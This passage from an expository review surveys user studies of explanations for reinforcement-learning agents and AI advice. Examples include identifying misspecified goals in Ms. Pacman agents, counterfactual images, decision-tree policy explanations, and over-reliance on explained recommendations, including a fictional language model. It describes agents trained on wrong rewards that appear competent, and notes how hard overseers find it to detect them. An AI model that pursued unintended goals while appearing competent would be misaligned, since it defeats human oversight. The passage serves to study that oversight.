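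Singh and colleagues measured whether people could identify what had changed in the environment. This comes close to knowing what would have to change for the agent to succeed, since undoing the change should restore the conditions it trained in. They did not ask participants to change anything, and they acknowledge that they did not directly study whether people can control an agent this way. They also did not ask what should be fixed in the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not measure whether people could identify a change in the environment or a fix for the agent. They describe their prediction and ranking tasks as tests of whether explanations are "actionable", but participants did not have to act on the agent or its environment.

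The environmental answer is still useful to someone who can't retrain the robot, because they can put the stove back and have coffee the same day. But once the robot works again, its owner may never report that it can't cope with a small change, and the fault will reappear the next time someone rearranges the kitchen.

Changes other than restoring the original conditions are less certain to work. Singh and colleagues say that users can steer an agent by altering its environment if its policy is robust, but they deliberately trained agents whose policies weren't. Moving the stove to a third location would probably have made those agents fail again. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe a robot that avoids a short route because the route passes some stairs, and suggest that the user could block the stairs. But a robot that has never encountered blocked stairs may still avoid the route.

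Influence predictors could come closer to identifying a fault in the agent, because they show the source of a reward or penalty. For Fear-water, the frog that never entered the river, they would probably identify the danger of drowning. But saying that the grass "feels safer" than the river would sound like sensible caution. A developer would need to know that the penalty is far too large, which the template doesn't show.

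Researchers could test both kinds of answer by letting people rearrange the kitchen, running the agent again to see whether it succeeds, and then asking them what the agent's developers should change.

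## Identifying an agent's goal from an explanation

The coffee robot's failures were obvious, but an agent trained on the wrong reward function can look competent because it has become good at something nobody wanted. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a Pacman agent that earned a small reward for every step in which no ghost caught it. It survived for 6,490 steps on average, about nine times as long as an agent trained on the ordinary rewards, but scored only 944 points to the other agent's 2,036. Someone who wants points would first have to notice that the agent is pursuing survival and then change its reward function, since more of the same training would only make it better at staying alive.

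Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They asked 100 people recruited online to pick a Ms. Pacman agent's goal from a list of four.

### Four goals and four explanations

The researchers trained one agent on each of these reward functions:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
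| Survive | +0.5 for every time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every time step alive |

Energy pills are also called power pills. A sensible player might pursue any of the first three goals. The fourth represents a badly wrong reward function, which teaches the agent to run into ghosts.

For each question, participants saw a scene from the game and one explanation of what an agent would do there:

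- The similar past video showed the agent playing on from a comparable moment in recorded play. As Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, describes, a program found this moment by compressing the network's internal activity into 16 numbers and looking for a close match.
- The predicted rewards were a chart of what the agent expected to receive at each of the next 40 time steps, with a written summary.
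- The next-action text named the agent's next move.
- The saliency map showed what most influenced that move.

Predicted rewards at each future step can distinguish agents that have the same Q-value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.5 at every step adds up to 5, and a reward of 1 at every other step also adds up to about 5, so the total can't distinguish an agent that survives from one that regularly eats dots. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) had the agent predict the reward at each future step separately. For the survey, they used a language model to describe the pattern in words, because reading the charts requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning.

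Each participant answered 16 questions, four with each explanation. The researchers paired each of the 20 scenes with all four agents equally often, so participants could not infer the goal from the scene alone. Anyone who ignored the explanation would be right 25 per cent of the time on average.

### How often people named the right goal

The last four columns show the number of correct answers out of about 100 for each goal.

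| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past video | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

With 400 answers per explanation, an accuracy between about 21 and 29 per cent is consistent with guessing, so the text and the maps may not have helped people identify the goal at all. People did better overall with predicted rewards, but mainly because of the life-losing agent. Without that agent, their accuracy was about 30 per cent. The video was the only explanation with which people did better than guessing for every goal. Forty-four people got at least three of their four answers right with the video, compared with at most nine for any other explanation and about five expected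 from guessing.

The video was least useful for the dot-eating agent. More people mistook it for the agent that ate pills and ghosts (46 answers) than identified it correctly (41). The confusion is understandable because Ms. Pacman eats dots on the way to almost everything else.

For someone deciding whether an agent needs adjustment, the most important question is whether they would recognise the life-losing agent without accusing the others. Towers and colleagues' published counts can answer this:

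| Explanation | Chose "lose a life" when it was the goal | Chose "lose a life" when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 50% | 8% |
| Similar past video | 45% | 10% |
| Next-action text | 26% | 20% |
| Saliency map | 16% | 20% |

Seeing either predicted rewards or videos made people much more likely to identify the agent with the absurd goal of losing lives, but they still missed it about half the time. Few people suspected the agents with sensible goals. The five-point difference between the two explanations could easily be due to chance.

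After watching the video, 28 people thought this agent wanted pills and ghosts, and 21 thought it was trying to survive. The agent's behaviour may explain these large mistakes. It runs towards ordinary ghosts, which may look like hunting. It keeps away from blue ghosts until they change back, because if it touched one, it would only eat the ghost. In a short clip, this would look like caution.

### What the minus sign gave away

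According to Towers and colleagues, predicted rewards helped people identify the life-losing agent because it was the only agent with negative rewards. People could identify it from the sign without understanding anything else in the chart.

The other three agents also received rewards in different patterns. The dot-eating agent received 1 point every two or three steps, the agent that ate pills and ghosts received 1 point every 20 to 30 steps, and the surviving agent received 0.5 at every step. Yet people mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating one 42 times and identified it correctly 27 times. Towers thinks they probably lacked the technical knowledge to connect the timing of rewards with a goal.

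The predictions themselves may also have been part of the problem. The further ahead a reward is, the less certain the agent is about when it will arrive, so the chart spreads it over several steps. A point every two or three steps then becomes a fairly level line between 0.33 and 0.5, which looks so much like the surviving agent's steady 0.5 that even an expert might struggle to tell the charts apart.

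The minus sign also depends on how the researchers wrote the reward function. If they had given the agent 1 point for losing a life, it would have learned much the same behaviour without any negative rewards. Sensible agents can have negative rewards too, such as the Frogger agents, which lost a point at every step. Someone who learned from this survey that negative numbers mean a bad goal would sometimes badly misjudge an agent.

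Summaries could avoid some of this confusion if the language model had more information about the game. When Towers told the model how a game awards points, its summaries named the source of the reward, such as a dot the agent would eat in five steps. A real user would want to know this, but it nearly gives away the answer in a test that asks people to identify the agent's goal.

### Saliency maps and single moves

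For all four goals, the most common answer after seeing a saliency map was wrong. People most often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts, and the life-losing agent for the dot-eating one. They also mistook the surviving agent and the one that ate pills and ghosts for each other. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the neural networks use. If people expect a dot-eating agent to attend to one area, but a different agent's network attends to it, they will keep choosing the wrong goal.

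This could well happen, but the survey is weak evidence for it. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. The pattern of answers is also compatible with people choosing without regard to the agent's goal (p ≈ 0.2). The clearest mistake was about the life-losing agent, which 37 people took for the dot-eating one and only 16 identified correctly.

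A simpler reason to expect saliency maps to do badly is that they could highlight the same object for agents with different goals. A nearby ghost matters to an agent that flees from it, one that hunts it and one whose goal is for it to end the game, so a viewer who saw the ghost highlighted would not know which way the agent was about to go. One participant also complained that the heat map was hard to interpret without movement.

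The next-action text gives the direction of only one move. In nine of the 20 scenes, agents with different goals had the same best action, so the text couldn't distinguish them. People chose "survive" for 46 per cent of the questions about the surviving agent, but also for 33 per cent of the questions about the others. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots. If so, an uninformative explanation may leave people with a charitable view of the agent, which would make a bad reward function harder to find.

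### Confidence without accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. After the four questions for each explanation, they also rated how easy the explanation made it to identify the goal and how well it helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers | Accuracy of those answers | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
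|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past video | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next-action text | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Predicted rewards | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |

Across all four explanations, people were confident or very confident in just over half of their answers, and about 62 per cent of those answers were wrong. With the next-action text, they were very confident in 48 answers, but only 10 of these (20.8 per cent) were correct, compared with the 12 expected from guessing.

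Towers and colleagues say that accuracy with the text fell as confidence rose. That depends heavily on the two ends of the scale, since only nine answers were very unconfident. In between, accuracy stayed at about 29 per cent whether people were unconfident, neutral or confident. It is safer to conclude that confidence carried no useful information about the text. It did carry some about the video, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for unconfident answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones. (Five very unconfident answers broke the pattern, and four of them were right.)

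The ratings of understanding were a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the text almost as highly as the video, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They rated predicted rewards lowest for both ease and understanding, but had the second-highest accuracy with them. A developer who chose between explanations by these ratings would correctly pick the video, but would rank the text above predicted rewards, which were much better at revealing the life-losing agent.

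The text probably felt helpful because a sentence such as "move left" is easy to understand, but participants could understand it without learning why the agent was moving left. They never found out whether an answer was correct, and their accuracy was about the same on the last question (30.7 per cent) as on the first (31.7 per cent). With feedback, they might have learned to doubt the text. The survey was realistic in this respect, though, because people using an explanation on an unfamiliar agent don't normally get such feedback.

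Experience with AI didn't clearly help either. The 39 participants who had some experience identified the agent's goal correctly 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.2 per cent for the others. These averages cover all four explanations, so experience may still have helped with the more technical one.

### What the survey did not compare

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Four questions per explanation give a noisy measure of each person's ability. The survey checked comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later, so some participants may have clicked through it. The agents also sometimes made moves that didn't serve their goals. If a dot-eating agent wanders away from the dots, a participant could reasonably infer that it isn't trying to eat them, but would get no credit for that answer.

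The survey also had no group without explanations. This matters less for the three explanations built around a still scene than it did in earlier studies, because people with only the scene would have scored about 25 per cent. It matters much more for the video, the only explanation that showed the agent playing, because a random clip of the same agent might have been just as useful. The survey therefore shows that people learn more about an agent's goal from watching it than from reading its next move or looking at a map. It does not show that choosing a similar past moment helps, and anyone who could run the agent could watch it play without an explanation method.

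The video and the predicted rewards were also Towers's own methods, and both concern what happens after the next move. The text and the map explain only the next move, which puts them at a disadvantage on a question about long-term goals. They might do better on a question about a single decision.

The survey tested each explanation separately, so it can't establish whether several together would work better. Towers proposes combining the video with predicted rewards, because the video is easy to follow and the rewards come from the agent's own estimates. This could help with the life-losing agent, because a viewer unsure whether it was hunting ghosts could check the predicted rewards for a minus sign. It would probably help less with the dot-eating agent, because both explanations led more people to choose pills and ghosts than dots.

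### Naming what an agent values with GANterfactual-RL

In Huber and colleagues' GANterfactual-RL study, people picked the objects an agent cared about instead of choosing from a list of complete goals. The explanation was a counterfactual image, as in Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders study. The new method works much like software that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra:

1. Record screens from the agent's play and sort them by the action the agent chose.
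2. Train a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen that belongs in another. Training rewards it for realistic images, for images that match the new action, and for changes that it can reverse to recover the original.
3. To explain a decision, give the network the current screen and a different action, and show the result beside the original.

If Pacman takes a detour to a pill but would go straight to it on an altered screen without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

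The researchers checked the images by feeding them back to the agents. With the new method, 46 to 59 per cent of the images produced the intended action, depending on the Pacman agent, compared with 20 to 28 per cent with Olson and colleagues' older method.

One agent prioritized blue ghosts, another power pills, and the third avoiding ordinary ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five important moments and chose up to two objects from a list of six. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and also choosing Pacman did not count against them. Picking at random would earn about 0.3 points out of 3.

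| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual images | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Participants shown GANterfactual-RL's images did significantly better than those shown no images (p = 0.001) and those shown the older method's images (p = 0.038). The gain is large, but some of it may come from keeping only the more attentive members of the GANterfactual-RL group. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded some, including those who never looked at the counterfactual images. They removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without images, to which that rule couldn't apply.

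Satisfaction did not rise with accuracy. After this task, people without images gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who saw the older method's images (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues report that the GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied than the group without images, but they tested only whether it was more satisfied (p = 0.996). A test in the other direction would have given a p-value of about 0.004, so the GANterfactual-RL group, which understood the agents best, was probably less satisfied than the group without images, which understood them worst. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images, and interpreting the images took effort.

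GANterfactual-RL measured satisfaction, not confidence, and found that an explanation helped people who didn't much like it. Towers and colleagues cite it, along with Septon and colleagues' work on reward bars, as further evidence that people perform poorly despite high confidence, but that description doesn't fit GANterfactual-RL well. In the Ms. Pacman survey, by contrast, people were confident and wrong, since they felt they understood an explanation that hardly helped them. Both results are reasons not to judge an explanation by its ratings.

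Knowing what the agents valued also didn't help people choose between them. Participants said which agent they would pick to score more points and which to survive longer, and neither kind of image made a significant difference to their choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing requires knowing the game as well as the agent. People often assume that an agent that lives longer will score more, but blue ghosts are worth so many points that an aggressive agent can score more in a much shorter game. A participant could therefore correctly identify that an agent was avoiding ghosts and still mistakenly pick it to score points.

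## When explanations lead people to trust an agent too much

In the Ms. Pacman survey, people were often confident in wrong answers about an agent's goal. People can also trust the agent itself too much. Some studies of explanations count any increase in trust as a success, which is reasonable only if the agent deserves the trust.

An explanation produces appropriate trust if it makes people trust good agents more and bad agents less. The table gives invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for one sound agent and one faulty agent.

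| Explanation | Trust in sound agent | Trust in faulty agent | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Explanations A and B both raise average trust by one point. A makes both agents look better, and B leaves people unable to tell the agents apart. Only C produces appropriate trust, and average trust with C is the same as with no explanation. A study that tested only the sound agent couldn't distinguish A from C, because trust in that agent would be 4.5 with either explanation.

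### Trust ratings for PolicyExplainer

PolicyExplainer, a visual tool from 2022, lets people ask an agent why it takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues built it by training a decision tree to copy the agent's policy. For a "why" question, the tool lists the conditions on the tree's path to that action. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the action the user suggests, and shows the rules for both actions. For a "when" question, it gives the three rules that cover the most states.

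The trees matched the policies at least 99 per cent of the time, so the rules described the agents' behaviour accurately. But a tree can match a bad policy as closely as a good one, so to distrust a bad agent, the user has to notice that a rule is a bad idea.

Ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, compared PolicyExplainer with written explanations. They rated PolicyExplainer much higher for gaining their trust (p < 0.005). If we pair each rating of PolicyExplainer with each rating of the written explanations, the written explanations score higher in only about two of the 100 pairs.

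The students gave these ratings after tasks with a single agent, a taxi that collects a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid. Mishra and colleagues did not plant a fault in it, and their training method should find the best policy for such a small game. High trust was therefore probably justified, but the students might have trusted a bad taxi just as much. Some of the difference may also have come from how easy the explanations were to read. Several students gave up on the long written ones, although those who finished reading one interpreted it correctly.

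The study did include an oddly behaved agent. StackBot, a robot that takes two boxes to a goal, can carry both at once, but its training had made it "cautious", so it carries one at a time. Whether this is a fault depends on what the owner wants. StackBot loses at most 12 points by making an unnecessary round trip on its 4-by-4 grid, and it earns 350 for delivering a box. Still, the reward function provides no incentive for the caution, since it deducts a point for each step and adds 20 for picking up a box.

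A user who asks when StackBot picks up a box learns that it does so only when it is carrying nothing. The answer is accurate and useful, but it describes the habit without explaining where it came from. All ten students found StackBot the most interesting agent because its behaviour was counterintuitive. They saw it only while exploring the tool freely, without the written explanations for comparison, and Mishra and colleagues don't report whether the students trusted it less than the taxi.

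The free session also included an agent that recommended drugs for HIV patients. Three medical researchers examined this agent separately. They found the tool easier to understand than the written explanations, and one suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values. Appropriate trust would matter far more for drug recommendations than in a taxi game, but the study did not compare a sound drug policy with a harmful one.

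The coffee-robot study also counted higher trust as a benefit, even though participants had just watched the robot fail. Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment came closer to testing whether people's trust was appropriate, because people trusted a policy less after seeing it make a wrong move.

### Visible formulas and persuasive highlights

Experiments on AI advice test over-trust better, though they come from outside reinforcement learning. An AI system recommends an answer, a person decides whether to accept it, and the researchers know when the answer is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Participants judge one answer at a time rather than how an agent will behave over a whole game.

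Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. One version of the model used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount, and another used eight features. Both versions gave the same rounded price for the ordinary apartments in the study.

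The model's formula prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high (p < 0.001). For a less unusual one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model.

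The third experiment did not replicate the main result. Its 1,000 participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw its formula were no worse at correcting the model than those who did not (p = 0.85).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload: people may have been too busy reading the formula to notice the number of bathrooms. This explanation is more plausible for the eight-feature version than for the two-feature version, which has only two numbers to multiply. Yet a fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature version and found the effect again. A simple formula may also persuade people because they can check that the price follows from it, even though this doesn't tell them whether the price makes sense.

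People's stated confidence predicted their behaviour poorly here too. In the first experiment, they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one (by 0.25 points out of 5), but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. Its estimates were more accurate than theirs, so they relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments, even though the same people relied on it too much for the strange one.

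A price formula explains a whole model, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested local explanations, which explain single recommendations. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as unaided people (84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the test), so accepting every recommendation was not the best strategy.

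About 100 people in each group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, either alone or with an explanation. One explanation for reviews highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer, while the explanation for the admission test was a short written argument.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people averaged 89 per cent with the AI's confidence score alone and 88 per cent when the AI also explained its preferred answer (p = 0.24). But explaining the preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, in effect encouraging them to accept its advice either way.

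Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. Without help, most people found these mistakes easy to spot. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing a few obvious errors led them to rely on the AI less. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

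### When checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations like these fail because checking them is about as much work as doing the task. Someone who sees highlighted words in a review, for example, still has to read the rest to know whether the AI is right. The paper also argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

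A simplified version of the argument is that a person will check the advice if

c < p · b

where *c* is the effort of checking, *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, and *b* is what it is worth to avoid a wrong answer. Suppose the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time and avoiding a mistake is worth three minutes of effort. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than 36 seconds. If solving a large maze takes two minutes but tracing a suggested path takes 15 seconds, the person will check only if they can see the path. In a small maze that takes ten seconds to solve, they will check anyway, so the path makes no difference.

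Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The main results fit the theory:

- Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. They made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide.
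- A written path ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information but was harder to follow. It did no better than a bare recommendation.
- People accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

In a smaller study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted any wrong advice. Together they saw only about 45 wrong recommendations, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be 6 or 7 per cent. A more serious problem is that a program that can mark its own illegal moves in blue could simply reject any answer that contains them.

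The ordinary highlights avoid this difficulty, because the person has to find the crossing. They still made the AI's mistakes unusually easy to catch, since every wrong answer came with an error that anyone could recognise. Explanations of reinforcement-learning agents seldom reveal such obvious errors. For example, a bar showing Fear-water's enormous penalty for drowning is easy to read, but a person can't tell that the penalty is a mistake without knowing how large it should be.

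The maze studies show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes a wrong answer easy to recognise. A price formula or a few highlighted words may not do this, so the maze results are compatible with the work on reviews and apartment prices.

### Language models that explain their answers

Language models usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

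The participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking the model why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but this is weak evidence that the answer was right, since ChatGPT may have been repeating a mistake.

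In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

| What Theta provided | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
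|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more often with bare answers that were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. For example, participants had to say whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. (It is about half.)

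Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is weaker for wrong answers, where the rise of 4.6 points could easily be chance (p is about 0.15, treating the answers as independent). Because agreement with right answers rose by 11 points, people who saw explanations were slightly more accurate overall, at 47.7 per cent compared with 44.5 per cent for those who saw only the answers. The effect on overall accuracy could be different with another mix of right and wrong answers.

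Sources alone came closest to producing appropriate reliance. People who saw them agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, and overall accuracy reached 52.6 per cent. Adding an explanation to the sources increased over-reliance, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer, but they answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to open a source, so some of this difference may be due to differences between the two groups.

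People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's people, but only 213 million out of 430 million. The contradictions arose naturally in just three questions, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap. But several participants pointed out the contradiction in the Brazilian figures, which anyone could check with a rough division.

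Theta differs greatly from a game-playing agent. Its explanations gave reasons to believe an answer was true, and didn't necessarily describe how a model had reached it. Reward bars and saliency maps are meant to show what influenced an agent's choice, and people usually can't disprove them by checking a web page. Participants also judged single answers, whereas someone deciding whether a Pacman agent needs adjustment has to generalise from a few moments to thousands of decisions.

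It is also uncertain how far these results apply to language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A supervisor might see the agent's written reasoning, which resembles Theta's explanations, or a log of its actions. The log is more like a source because the supervisor can check it against what happened. But checking a long log takes much more effort than checking one link, and the Theta experiment did not test whether people would make that effort.

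### What has reduced over-trust

The strongest evidence is for making advice easy to check. The maze studies directly varied how much effort checking took, and the Theta experiment assigned sources at random. In both cases, people accepted wrong advice less often when they had a practical way to test it, although neither involved a reinforcement-learning agent.

Warnings about a particular case can also reduce excessive trust. In the fourth apartment experiment, some people saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They departed further from the model's inflated prices (p < 0.001), and a visible formula no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers already knew which apartments needed a warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to find unusual cases, but it would miss some, and people might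 then trust the pricing model too much when no warning appeared.

There is less evidence that showing people an AI's uncertainty improves their decisions. Bansal and colleagues showed a confidence score to everyone who received advice, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the score reduced over-reliance. They also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for only the AI's top answer when its confidence was high, and for its top two answers when its confidence was low.

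For the beer reviews, the 25 recommendations in which the AI had low confidence included seven of its eight mistakes. The adaptive explanation made people less inclined to accept these recommendations, as intended, but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The other 18 were correct, so people who were more suspicious of all 25 could lose as many right answers as they gained. They also needed some way to tell which recommendations to reject.

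For reinforcement-learning agents, showing people an agent's weak moments has the most direct support as a way to reduce excessive trust, although that support comes from hand-made examples in the Pong experiment. This may help people notice faults that look like failures, but it would do little to expose an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

Other ideas are still proposals. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, because seeing the model's formula did no harm in the experiment that used this order. But that experiment differed from the others in several ways, and they didn't randomly assign people to estimate before or after seeing the model's estimate. They also suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them. Kim and colleagues propose highlighting contradictions in a language model's answer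 to make them easier to find, but their participants had to notice the contradictions unaided.
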